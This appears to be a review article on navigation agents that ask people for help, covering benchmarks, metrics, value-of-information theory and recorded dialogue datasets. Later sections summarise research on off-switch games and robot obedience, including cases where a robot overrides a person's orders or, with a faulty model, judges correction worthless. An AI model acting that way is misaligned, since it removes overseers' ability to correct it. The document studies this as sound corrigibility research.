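# Navigation agents that ask people for help when they are unsure

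## The task, the helper and the measures

A navigation agent is a computer program that uses camera images to steer through a building or along streets towards a goal. It may control a real robot, but in most research it moves a virtual body through a digital copy of a house. A person tells it in everyday language where to go or what to find. The earliest agents of this kind got one instruction and no further help. Since about 2018, researchers have also worked on agents that can stop on the way to ask for directions, a better description of the goal, or confirmation that they have found it.

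The navigator is the agent that moves and may ask for help. The helper answers its questions and can be a person, a program, or a model that plays a person. A good answer can save a long search, but every question takes somebody's time, and a navigator that asks at every corner saves a human helper little or no work. Much of the research therefore studies when asking raises success and how a program can tell that it is unsure. Both questions matter for the wider problem of building machines that leave a decision to a person at the right moments.

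### One episode: "Find the picture"

An episode is one attempt at one task. Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation*, describe one in which a user types "Find the picture" but the home contains several. The simulator places the navigator at a random spot 5 to 20 metres' walk from the right picture. The test homes contain on average about five distractors, which are other objects of the target's category. The navigator has no map and no photograph of the target. The user knows which picture she means, and the set-up assumes that she answers truthfully.

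At every step, the navigator receives a camera image and picks one of five actions: move forward 0.25 metres, turn left 15 degrees, turn right 15 degrees, stop, or ask. While no picture is in sight, it explores by heading for whichever edge of the explored space looks most promising. When an object detector detects a picture on a wall, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, describes it, for example as a black frame around a photograph of a family. Such models sometimes describe things that are not in the image, so a language model generates questions to check the description and removes the details on which the vision-language model's answers are uncertain.

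The language model then scores how well the cleaned description fits the facts the user has supplied, which at the start are just the word "picture". If the score is 7 or more, the navigator stops and declares the target found. If it is below 5, the navigator moves on without asking anything. In between, it asks the user a freely worded question. Suppose it asks what the picture shows, and the user says a harbour. The navigator adds this to its facts. The family photograph now fits badly, and so will every later picture without a harbour, without the user being asked again. In the episode that Taioli and colleagues sketch, the navigator asks three times, passes one detection without asking, and stops at the last.

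The attempt succeeds if the navigator stops within 0.25 metres of a marked viewpoint for the right picture. It fails if the navigator stops anywhere else or uses up its 500 actions.

### Three tasks and two kinds of simulator

Finding one particular object, as in this episode, is called instance goal navigation. The request can be as short as "the bed" or as detailed as "the unmade bed near the open window", both examples from *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (2026).

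In an older task, the navigator follows a route instruction. Peter Anderson and colleagues established this task in *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) with the Room-to-Room dataset, which holds 21,567 instructions averaging 29 words. The instructions describe the route step by step, such as going upstairs, passing the table, turning left and taking the middle door. In a third task, the instruction names only a category, such as a refrigerator, and any refrigerator will do. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) points out that this task requires general knowledge of what refrigerators look like and where people keep them.

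An instruction is ambiguous if it fits more than one goal and underspecified if it does not describe the route. "Find the refrigerator" is only underspecified in a home with one refrigerator, but "Find the picture" is both in a home with six pictures. Detailed routes leave less to ask about. Gu, Stefani and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *Vision-and-Language Navigation* and found no dataset that combined a step-by-step route with free dialogue. They noted that navigators already did relatively well on such routes in most simulated buildings.

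The simulators are either graph-based or continuous. A graph simulator stores a building as fixed viewpoints, each with a panoramic photograph, and links neighbouring viewpoints. The simulator used for Room-to-Room has 10,800 panoramas from 90 buildings. The navigator moves by jumping to a neighbouring viewpoint, so it cannot hit a chair or end up half a metre off course. In a continuous simulator such as Habitat, which Meta develops, the navigator can have any position and heading. It moves by small steps and turns, and furniture can block its path. Anderson and colleagues recommended continuous simulators in 2018 because they are closer to the conditions a real robot faces.

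Advice is easier to follow on a graph than in continuous space. On a graph, a helper can name the next viewpoint and the navigator can go there without error. In continuous space, "go left" doesn't specify how far to go or what to go around. Several early datasets with help requests or dialogue use graphs, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). Results on these datasets therefore leave out part of the difficulty of acting on advice.

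### When to ask, what to ask, how to use the answer

A navigator that can ask faces three separate decisions, and a system can handle one of them well and another badly. The formal description in Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIN*, shows where each decision sits. At step $t$ the navigator draws its action from a policy:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, l_t, y_0, h_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the sensors currently show, $l_t$ is the navigator's estimate of its own position, $y_0$ is the original instruction, and $h_t$ is the record of all questions and answers so far. Asking is an action, like moving and stopping. The asking policy is the part of the policy that decides at each step whether to ask. The wording that goes with this action determines what is asked. The answer is then added to $h_t$, and is useful only if later actions depend on it.

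Designers often settle one or two of these decisions in advance. In some tasks the navigator can only signal for help, so it does not have to word a question. SAIN, built by Cao and colleagues, follows written rules for when to ask and what type of question to use. It asks for a description of the target at the start or whenever it has too little information. It asks for directions at a junction where it has not asked before, if it has not yet confirmed a target. It asks a yes-or-no question about a possible target once the object is close and stays visible over several frames.

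Work on SAIN focused mainly on how to use the answers. Cao and colleagues argue that many systems treat an answer as a hint for the next move, so its effect fades once the navigator enters another room. SAIN instead saves each answer in a lasting record. It adds descriptions to a list of facts about the target, uses directions to mark a corridor on the map, and stores a yes or no as a label on the object in question.

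### Four sources of uncertainty

A navigator can be unsure for quite different reasons, and a person cannot help equally with all of them.

The case for asking a question is clearest when the instruction is ambiguous. If the user could mean any of six pictures, even a very good camera can't show the agent which one she has in mind, but she can tell it in a sentence.

A navigator that doesn't know the route can search instead of asking, but asking shortens the walk if the helper knows the building. Cao and colleagues use a search for a washing machine to show how identifying the target differs from knowing the route. The navigator first asks what the machine looks like and learns that it is a white-grey front-loader in the storage room. It still doesn't know how to reach the storage room, so it asks for the way at step 14 and again in a hallway at step 198.

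Unclear perception is a different problem. The navigator cannot tell from its own image whether the frame is black, or whether the thing on the wall is a picture at all. Whether a person can settle this depends on what they can see. In the test by Taioli and colleagues, the simulated user has an image of the target but no view through the navigator's camera, so it can say what colour the frame should be but cannot check the frame in front of the robot. The navigator has to do that check itself, which is the purpose of the self-questioning described above. The helper in SAIN's tests, by contrast, has access to the scene and answers yes only if the right object is in the current view and within 3 metres.

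Of the four problems, a situation unlike the training data is the hardest for a helper to fix. *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (Francis, Kitamura and colleagues, 2021) explains that navigators that learn by imitating correct routes tend to overfit to the buildings they trained in and do poorly in new ones. Taioli and colleagues tested two trained navigators, neither of which could ask for help, on object categories from their training and on new ones. Success fell from 8.2% to 2.6% for one and from 6.6% to 0.2% for the other. Success can also fall when a system moves from simulation to a physical robot. Wang and colleagues tested several systems on a robot in ten scenes, and one that relied on a colour camera alone dropped from 61% success in simulation to 22%. Another, which separates route planning from motor control, reached 51% on the robot, so the size of the drop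 depends heavily on the system.

A person can help a navigation agent that is stuck by naming the next turn or opening a door that blocks the way, but cannot give it the skill it lacks, so it may get stuck again at the next corner. The agent also learns to estimate its own uncertainty from the same training as its other outputs, so in unfamiliar surroundings it may be wrong without any sign of doubt and never ask for help.

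### Who answers

Helpers differ greatly in how much information they have. Most in the literature are oracles, meaning simulated helpers with information that the navigator lacks. The most direct kind computes the shortest path to the goal and returns the next correct move. In VNLA, a 2019 task in which the navigator looks for objects indoors, the oracle responds to a help signal with a small subtask from a fixed script. Gu and colleagues report that its successor, HANNA, uses a neural network to word the replies.

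In *Ask to Evolve*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their oracle the navigator's position, the target's location, a map and the shortest path. The oracle is a large AI model, and it may share this information only in words, as directions and landmarks. The navigator ran on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model. It succeeded in 86 of 100 route-following episodes without asking questions and in all 100 when it could ask.

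The 14 failures therefore came from missing information that a helper can put into words. A person in the building might not have prevented all of them, because this oracle always knows the right route and is never busy. The same model also played both roles, in separate sessions, and it may word directions in the way it interprets best. The figure is better read as an upper limit on what help can do.

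The simulated user in the "Find the picture" test gets much less information. It is a vision-language model with a high-resolution image of the target and no map. Taioli and colleagues compared it with 20 real people, who handled a total of 40 episodes. The navigator found the target in 42.5% of episodes with either kind of helper, and asked an average of 1.10 questions with the simulated user and 1.29 with the participants. They conclude that the simulation is reliable enough for repeatable tests. The result is somewhat reassuring, but a comparison over 40 episodes could easily miss a true gap of ten percentage points. The participants also had an image of the target to answer from, which made answering easier than it would be for a user who only half remembers a picture in another room.

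Human helpers may not know enough to give good directions. In CVDN, a dataset of recorded dialogues between two people, the person who answers can see the best next steps. The guide in Talk the Walk, a dataset from 2018, has a map and knows the destination but doesn't know where the tourist is. The pair must first work out the tourist's position, and any directions the guide gives before then are guesses. A remote operator with no camera feed or position signal would have the same problem helping a lost delivery robot.

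### The measures

Success rate is the share of episodes that end within a set distance of the goal. Anderson and colleagues add two conditions. The navigator must signal that it has finished, so that passing the goal by chance does not count. Distance should follow the walkable path, because a navigator 2 metres from the goal in a straight line may still have to walk 15 metres around a wall. The survey by Wang and colleagues, however, defines the distance to the goal as a straight line.

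The distance threshold for success also varies, so a success rate is hard to interpret without it. Route-following tests usually accept a stop within 3 metres of the goal. The object-finding benchmarks that Sheng and colleagues used required a stop within 0.25 metres of an accepted viewpoint, and in one case within 0.1 metres.

SPL, short for success weighted by path length, lowers the score of successful but roundabout routes:

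$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k \in \text{successes}} \min\left(1, \frac{d_k}{w_k}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of all episodes, $d_k$ is the length of the shortest path in episode $k$, and $w_k$ is the distance the navigator walked. The sum includes only successful episodes, so a failure adds nothing. A navigator scores 0.5 if it always succeeds but walks twice the necessary distance, or if it takes the shortest path in half its episodes and fails in the rest. It scores 0.25 if it fails in half its episodes and walks twice the necessary distance in the others.

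SPL does not penalise an agent for stopping to ask for help. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) criticises it for ignoring pauses and pivots, and *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) makes the same criticism about turning in place. If the goal is 10 metres away, a navigator that finds it alone after 16 metres scores 0.63, while one that stops three times to question someone and finds it after 11 metres scores 0.91. *ObjectNav Revisited* also warns against comparing SPL between datasets whose shortest paths differ much in length, since a short path leaves little room for detours.

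Goal progress is the number of metres by which the navigator reduces its distance to the goal. A navigator that starts 20 metres away and stops 8 metres away has made 12 metres of progress, but the episode is still a failure if success means stopping within 3 metres of the goal. If it starts 5 metres away and stops 9 metres away, its progress is minus 4 metres, and the average over the two episodes is 4 metres. The measure suits long and difficult searches because it counts partial progress, but a navigator can have a good average and still rarely reach the goal.

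Question count is the average number of questions per episode. Papers have to report it alongside the other measures unless the benchmark includes questions in a weighted success rate. Taioli and colleagues average over successful episodes only, whereas Sheng and colleagues average over all episodes. If an agent asks 1 and 2 questions in two successful episodes and 4 in each of two failed ones, the average is 1.5 by the first method and 2.75 by the second. Sheng and colleagues list their own 2.83 questions in the same column as the earlier system's 1.13, on the same benchmark. Their navigator succeeded in every episode, so the 2.83 covers all of them, while the 1.13 covers only the 6.7% of episodes in which the earlier navigator found its target.

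## Theory: when a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking if the answer saves more, on average, than the question costs. Decision theorists call this average saving the value of information. To calculate it, start with the expected loss if the navigator acts now on its best guess. Then take each answer the helper might give, work out the navigator's best response and the expected loss that remains, and average these losses according to how likely each answer is. The value of a question $q$ is the difference:

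$$V(q)=\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,s)]-\mathbb{E}_y\left[\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,s)\mid y]\right]$$

Here $s$ is the fact the navigator is unsure of, such as which door leads to the goal. The loss from taking action $a$ when $s$ is true is $L(a,s)$, and $y$ is the answer. The navigator should ask if $V(q)$ exceeds the cost $c$ of the question. The navigator can always ignore an answer, so by its own estimate $V(q)$ is never negative, but $V(q)$ is often smaller than $c$.

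### Two doors

Suppose the goal is behind one of two doors, and the navigator gives the left one a probability of 0.6. Choosing the wrong door loses 10 and asking a question loses 3, both in a common unit such as minutes of people's time. If the navigator doesn't ask, it goes left and is wrong four times in ten, so it loses 4 on average. If it asks a helper who is always right, it loses only the 3 for the question, so it should ask.

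Now suppose the helper is right only 80% of the time, whichever door is correct. The navigator has to update its probabilities after each answer:

| Helper's answer | Chance of this answer | Probability of left afterwards | Best choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.56 | 0.86 | Left | 1.43 |
| Right | 0.44 | 0.27 | Right | 2.73 |

The two losses average 2 when weighted by their probabilities. Adding the loss from the question itself brings the total for asking to 5, which is worse than the loss of 4 from acting at once. The navigator should go left without asking.

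If the navigator starts with 0.9 confidence in the left door, the same helper's answer has no value. An answer of "right" lowers the probability of left only to 0.69, so left is still the better choice. Neither answer can change what the navigator does, so it should not ask if there is even a small penalty for asking.

### Why a confidence threshold is not enough

Many simple designs ask whenever the navigator's confidence falls below a fixed number. The two-door case shows what such a rule leaves out. Let $p$ be the probability of the likelier door, $r$ the helper's accuracy and $C$ the cost of a wrong door. The value of the question is then

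$$V = C\cdot\max(0,\; r-p)$$

and the navigator should ask only if $p < r - c/C$. With the numbers above, it should ask a perfect helper whenever its confidence is below 0.7. For the helper who is right 80% of the time the cut-off drops to 0.5, and since the likelier of two doors always has at least that probability, the question never pays. If a wrong door costs 100, perhaps because it opens onto a staircase, the cut-offs rise to 0.97 and 0.77. A fixed threshold is therefore right for only one combination of helper, price and stakes.

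The navigator's confidence in its best option also doesn't determine how much a particular question will help. Suppose a truthful helper answers only yes or no, and the navigator asks, "Is it the second door?" If there are two doors, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the answer identifies the right door and saves 4. If there are five doors, one at 0.6 and four at 0.1 each, the answer helps only if it is yes, which has probability 0.1, so asking saves 1. If the penalty for asking is 3, the navigator should ask when there are two doors but not when there are five, although its confidence is 0.6 in both cases.

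A navigator can often get information without a helper, for example by looking round a corner. If a look costs 1 and identifies the right door 90% of the time, looking and then choosing costs 2 on average, which is less than either choosing immediately or asking the perfect helper. A robot deciding whether to ask should therefore compare asking with taking another look, as well as with moving on.

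Valuing questions one at a time can miss the value of asking several. At 0.9 confidence, one answer from the 80% helper has no value because it can't change the decision, but answers from two such helpers can if their errors are independent. If both say "right", the probability of left drops to 0.36 and the navigator should switch. This happens rarely, so the pair of answers saves only 0.28 on average, and asking both is worthwhile only if each question imposes very little burden.

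All of these calculations depend on how accurate the navigator thinks its helper is. Suppose the navigator is 0.6 confident in its choice and believes the helper is perfect, but the answers are no better than a coin toss. It loses 3 by asking and another 5 on average by following the answer, for a total of 8, twice the average loss from not asking. The calculations also assume that the navigator's own 0.6 is accurate. Methods such as conformal prediction, which uses past cases to build sets of options containing the right one with a chosen probability, address errors in that number, but they don't set the loss assigned to a question or a mistake.

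### Information gain and decision value

Costs of mistakes are hard to specify in advance, so many designers measure how much an answer reduces uncertainty instead. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possible goals have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$, their entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

It is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Two equally likely doors have an entropy of 1 bit, and eight have 3 bits. Expected information gain is the average fall in entropy that an answer would bring. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, apply this to instance goal navigation:

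$$\text{EIG}(q)=H[p_t(S)]-\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[H[p_t(S\mid q,a)]\big]$$

Here $S$ is the hidden target, $p_t$ is the navigator's belief about it at step $t$, and $a$ now stands for the answer. In the two-door case at 0.6, the entropy is 0.97 bits. A perfect helper removes all of it, while the 80% helper removes 0.27 bits on average.

At 0.9 confidence, the 80% helper's answer still provides 0.10 bits of information, but it cannot change the choice of door. A navigator that asks whenever it expects to learn something would ask here and gain nothing from the answer. Entropy falls on average whenever the possible answers would shift the probabilities, but the expected loss falls only if at least one answer would shift them enough to change the action.

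Information gain also ignores how much extra walking each mistake causes. Suppose the user's keys are equally likely to be in either of two wings of a building, and at any of eight places along a shelf in that wing. Walking to the wrong wing wastes 40 metres, while searching the whole shelf takes 1 metre. Asking for the place on the shelf gives 3 bits but saves at most 1 metre, while asking for the wing gives 1 bit and saves 20 metres on average. A navigator that maximises information gain would ask about the shelf first.

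Zhao and colleagues prefer the question that reduces uncertainty most relative to its cost, with costs taken from data. This ratio ranks the questions, but it does not show whether even the best one is worth asking. Deciding that requires knowing how much of the user's time each bit of information is worth, which depends on how serious the mistakes are. The formula is also hard to use directly because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can observe the true probabilities of the possible targets in a real scene. They therefore use it as motivation and estimate the value of different kinds of information from texts that people wrote about routes and objects.

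### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The two-door calculation requires estimates of how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. A robot in an unfamiliar building may have no estimate of either, and it can't learn by trying both doors if one opens onto a staircase. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study what such an agent can achieve if it is allowed to ask a mentor. They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, including a crashed vehicle.

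The agent faces $T$ situations one after another. In each situation $x_t$ it either picks an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what she would do, and the agent then does that. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of all payoffs is the probability of getting through the whole run. The agent never sees these payoffs. Its regret is the gap between the mentor's chance of getting through and its own:

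$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where $\pi^m(x_t)$ is the mentor's action. The product makes the standard strict, because small risks add up. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

Learning from the mentor requires some link between one situation and the next. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

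$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

The loss from reusing old advice can grow no faster than a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

This assumption is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks questions on a share of steps that falls towards zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice in one section is no help in the others. The agent has to guess wherever it hasn't asked. Each wrong guess carries only a slight risk, but over a long run the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

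The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. The VC dimension and the stricter Littlestone dimension measure this complexity, which is how freely the policies in a class can combine actions across situations. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also be partly random, so that no adversary can pick each one exactly.

Under these conditions a simple algorithm works. The agent keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It draws a policy from this set and takes the action that policy picks if the mentor has advised that action in a similar situation. Otherwise it asks. It also asks at random moments, even in familiar situations, which lets it discover errors it had no reason to suspect. The weighting keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar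 situations keeps them small. If situations are described by $n$ numbers, the regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Over longer runs, the agent therefore gets closer to the mentor's level of safety while asking on a smaller share of steps.

A robot could avoid falling down the stairs by never leaving its dock, but then it would never find the kitchen. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore extend the result to agents that must also do their job, in environments where some actions permanently rule out others. They illustrate the difficulty with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No agent can tell them apart without help. Their measure of regret compares the agent's total reward with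 what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that falls down the stairs keeps accumulating regret for the rest of the run. They prove that the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero as the run gets longer.

The number of questions in the follow-up grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is how many numbers describe the agent's situation. Ignoring constants, an agent that takes a million steps would ask about 100,000 questions if $n$ is 2, 530,000 if it is 10 and 930,000 if it is 100. Halving the share of steps on which the agent asks requires a run 64 times longer when $n$ is 2 and about four million times longer when it is 10. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm avoids few questions when $n$ is large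 and isn't ready for practical use. They expect starting from recorded data to help considerably, since the agent would not have to cover every kind of situation by asking.

The assumption about distance is the hardest to meet for a robot in a building. Two doorways can look almost identical to a camera even though only one opens onto a stairwell. The agent needs a similarity measure that places them far apart, and the follow-up assumes that it computes such distances without error. In effect, the agent must already be able to recognise every unfamiliar situation, which is a large part of the practical problem.

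The mentor must also know the agent's situation, unlike the guide in Talk the Walk, and be available at every step, though the follow-up concedes that she may not be. She need not be perfect, but regret measures the gap between the agent's performance and hers, so the guarantee is only as good as she is. If she would have sent the robot down the stairs, following her counts as no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid a dangerous application if no almost always safe mentor exists for it.

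Both sets of results count the agent's questions but don't measure how much each one burdens the person asked. The follow-up treats regret and the number of questions as separate goals because it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. The theory can show that an agent will need less help over time, but it cannot determine whether a particular question is worth interrupting someone for.

### Uncertainty about what the person wants

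Sometimes the navigator knows the building but is unsure what the user wants it to do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this case with a robot that works for a person but does not know exactly how much she values its plan. The robot can carry out the plan, which is worth an unknown amount $U$ to her; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

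Suppose a robot looking for a lost phone considers searching a bedroom. It believes there is a 70% chance that the owner would welcome this, a benefit of 10, and a 30% chance that she would strongly object, a loss of 15. Going in without asking is worth 7 minus 4.5, or 2.5 on average. If the robot asks first, she lets it in when she would benefit and stops it when she wouldn't, which is worth 7 on average. Asking therefore gains 4.5, even though the robot thought she would probably welcome the search.

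In general, the gain from deferring is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if she decides rationally, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad for her. This is the value of information again, with a free question. Her decision tells the robot whether $U$ is above or below zero, and the robot benefits because it has no aim other than hers.

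The robot also loses some of its reason to defer as she becomes less reliable. If the owner in the bedroom example makes the right decision only 80% of the time, whatever is at stake, the gain falls from 4.5 to 2.2. At 60% it is slightly negative, and the robot does better on average by going in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they show that

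$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(\text{correction})$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's approval depends on the real value of the plan. The second is the expected loss from letting her overrule the robot's best guess. In their example where the second term dominates, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

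Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Making it more uncertain to encourage deference reduces its usefulness, and the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The argument fits some navigation questions much better than others. A user knows which picture she means and whether she wants a robot in her bedroom, but she may not know which corridor is blocked. In that case, her approval of a route is weak evidence that the route is good. She also has to be there to answer and has to want the robot to succeed, which a passer-by might not.

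Asking also takes up the owner's attention, which weakens the case further. In the bedroom example, a question that costs 3 is worth asking an owner who always decides correctly, but not one who is right 80% of the time. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examine the assumption that feedback costs nothing, along with the assumptions that the person is rational and that the game lasts only one round. In a longer game, a robot that accepts being switched off gives up everything it could still have learned or done. In most navigation tasks the person only redirects the robot, so this objection applies less to asking a question at a junction than to handing over control permanently.

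### A person who gives wrong directions

In the off-switch game, the person speaks when the robot consults her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what a robot should do once it has an order. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot may follow the order or do what it thinks she really wants. It learns her preferences from her orders, assuming that she picks better actions more often but sometimes makes mistakes.

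Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best use of a person's orders as evidence of what she wants never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. Always obeying is optimal only if the person never errs. For example, a user who wants to go to the kitchen might occasionally say "left" when she means "right". A robot with a map can notice that left leads away from the kitchen and turn right. The more often she errs, the more the robot can eventually gain by using its own judgement, but the robot also takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are less reliable evidence.

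This weakens the case for deference only if the robot's model of the person is sound. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose model left out some features the person cared about. These robots obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, a user may say "left" because a baby is asleep along the shorter route. A robot that considers only distance would treat the instruction as a mistake, take the shorter route and wake the baby. Robots whose model included irrelevant features erred towards obedience but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

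As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues had the robot follow the first ten orders and check how often its own model would have led it to the same actions. If the model often disagrees with the orders, it is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises a similar concern about the off-switch result. It argues that the first version of an advanced system may well contain errors, and that people should be able to redirect it in spite of them. A robot with a faulty model can calculate that a person's correction is worthless when it most needs one.

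### When each side knows something the other does not

Human helpers in navigation rarely know everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this gap in knowledge can make it optimal for an agent to act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty.

In their example, an assistant has code that would delete files on a person's computer. She knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely. The old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and -1 on version 2.0. The new code is worth 5 on version 2.0 and -5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer. If the assistant always waits for approval, a person with version 1.0 has to refuse every time,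 because she can't tell useful code from code that would cause a crash. The pair earns 1 on average. If the assistant runs the old code at once and asks only about the new code, they earn 1.75 on average.

The user in the "Find the picture" test is in a similar position. She knows which picture she wants but cannot see what is in front of the camera, so she has no good basis for answering "Shall I stop here?" Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the person knows everything relevant that the machine has observed, or if the machine can pass on its whole observation. A robot that sends its camera image with the question comes closer to meeting the second condition than one that sends only words.

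Partial improvements do not always have this effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the person more information, or letting the person and the machine exchange a limited message, makes the machine defer less often under the best joint policy. The expected payoff never falls when the two can share more, so less deference is not a loss in these games. Garber and colleagues assume that the person is rational, that there is only one decision to make, and that looking at an image takes the person no time or effort.

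## Recorded dialogues: what people ask when they are lost

How much a question helps depends partly on what the helper knows. Several research groups have studied this by recording pairs of people. One person moves through a simulated house, along a street or through a small maze and may ask questions, while the other knows the goal and gives directions. The recordings show how people word their requests for help and also serve as training data for navigation agents.

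### CVDN: a vague hint and a helper who sees everything

In *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019) describe CVDN, a set of 2,050 dialogues they recorded in 83 simulated houses. They paired workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and connected them by text chat. Each episode began with a hint such as "The goal room contains a plant". Two to four rooms in the house had a plant, and the hint gave no route. One worker, the navigator, started far from all of these rooms and could walk, type a question or guess that the current room was the goal. After a wrong guess, the navigator had to ask a question before moving again.

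The helper always saw the navigator's view. When the navigator asked a question, the helper could also play an animation of the next five steps along the shortest route before typing an answer. Each step leads from one panorama to the next and covers 2.25 metres on average.

Pairs needed about three exchanges on average and 13 at most. Navigators took 25.0 steps on average, compared with 17.4 for the planner's shortest route. In about 5% of dialogues, the navigator found the room without asking anything. Thomason and colleagues call these lucky guesses, because the hint always fitted more than one room.

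Two of the researchers then labelled every utterance in a random sample of 100 dialogues that had at least one exchange. Over 90% of these dialogues contained phrases that make sense only from the navigator's position and heading, such as "turn slightly to your right". In 12.5%, someone corrected a mistake, such as a helper mixing up left and right. In 14%, understanding an utterance required knowing where the navigator had already been.

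The researchers labelled 22.7% of the navigators' utterances as vacuous, such as "Ok, now where?" A helper who can see the navigator's view and the next five steps can answer that perfectly well, so a button marked "help" would have worked equally well. (The same table puts vacuous utterances in only 6% of dialogues. That would mean about 13 of them per dialogue, so one of the two figures is probably wrong or counted differently.)

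CVDN is therefore a weak guide to how to word an informative question. It is also an imperfect guide to when to ask, since navigators asked some questions only because a wrong guess had blocked them.

### Navigating from a dialogue history

Thomason and colleagues turned the recordings into a task called navigation from dialogue history. They cut each dialogue at its exchanges, which produced 7,415 stretches of walking. For each stretch, a model receives the name of the target object and all questions and answers so far. It starts where the person stood and is scored on goal progress, which is how many metres closer it gets to the goal room.

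The model can learn from the planner's route of up to five steps, which the helper saw before answering, or from the path the person actually took. The person's path was usually longer, because people often kept walking past the end of the directions and relied on their sense of how houses are laid out. Training worked best on a mixture that used the person's path if it passed through the end of the planner's route, and the planner's route otherwise.

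To find out how much the dialogue helps, Thomason and colleagues trained the same simple neural network with different amounts of it. These are the results in test houses that the network had not seen in training:

| What the network receives | Goal progress (metres) |
|---|---|
| Camera images only | 1.74 |
| Images and target object | 1.90 |
| The above and the last answer | 2.05 |
| The above and the question before that answer | 2.27 |
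| The above and all earlier exchanges | 2.35 |

In Thomason and colleagues' tests, agents given the full dialogue history did significantly better than agents given only the target object, but not significantly better than agents given the last answer or the last exchange. The earlier exchanges added only 8 centimetres of progress towards the goal. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that looking further back in the dialogue improves performance. In houses from the training set, more dialogue made no significant difference, because a network that used only the images could rely on what it had memorised.

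People made about 8.5 metres of progress per stretch in the test houses, far more than this first network. Later models have closed most of the gap. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare four in *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress*. NaviLLM, a navigator built on a language model with about 7.4 billion parameters, scores highest in unseen test houses, at 7.90 metres. Their own model reaches 6.90 metres with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters. It tracks which parts of the directions it has already carried out, so that it doesn't turn left twice for one "turn left". On a separate set of unseen validation houses, their model is slightly ahead of NaviLLM, at 6.44 metres to 6.16, so the ranking of the two is not settled. Zhao and colleagues have also tested TANDEM, their question-asking navigator, on CVDN.

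These scores measure how well a model acts on help that somebody else requested, since the model never chooses to ask. A model can score higher than the human figure because it may keep walking towards the goal where the person stopped to ask again.

### Helpers who cannot see the navigator

In three other collections, the helper doesn't know where the navigator is. The earliest, *Talk the Walk* (de Vries, Shuster and colleagues, 2018), used street photographs of New York. *The RobotSlang Benchmark* (Banerjee, Thomason and Corso, 2020) used a small robot car in a tabletop maze. *DialNav* (Han, Min and colleagues, 2025) used simulated houses like those in CVDN, and its recordings are called RAIN, short for Remote Assistance in Navigation.

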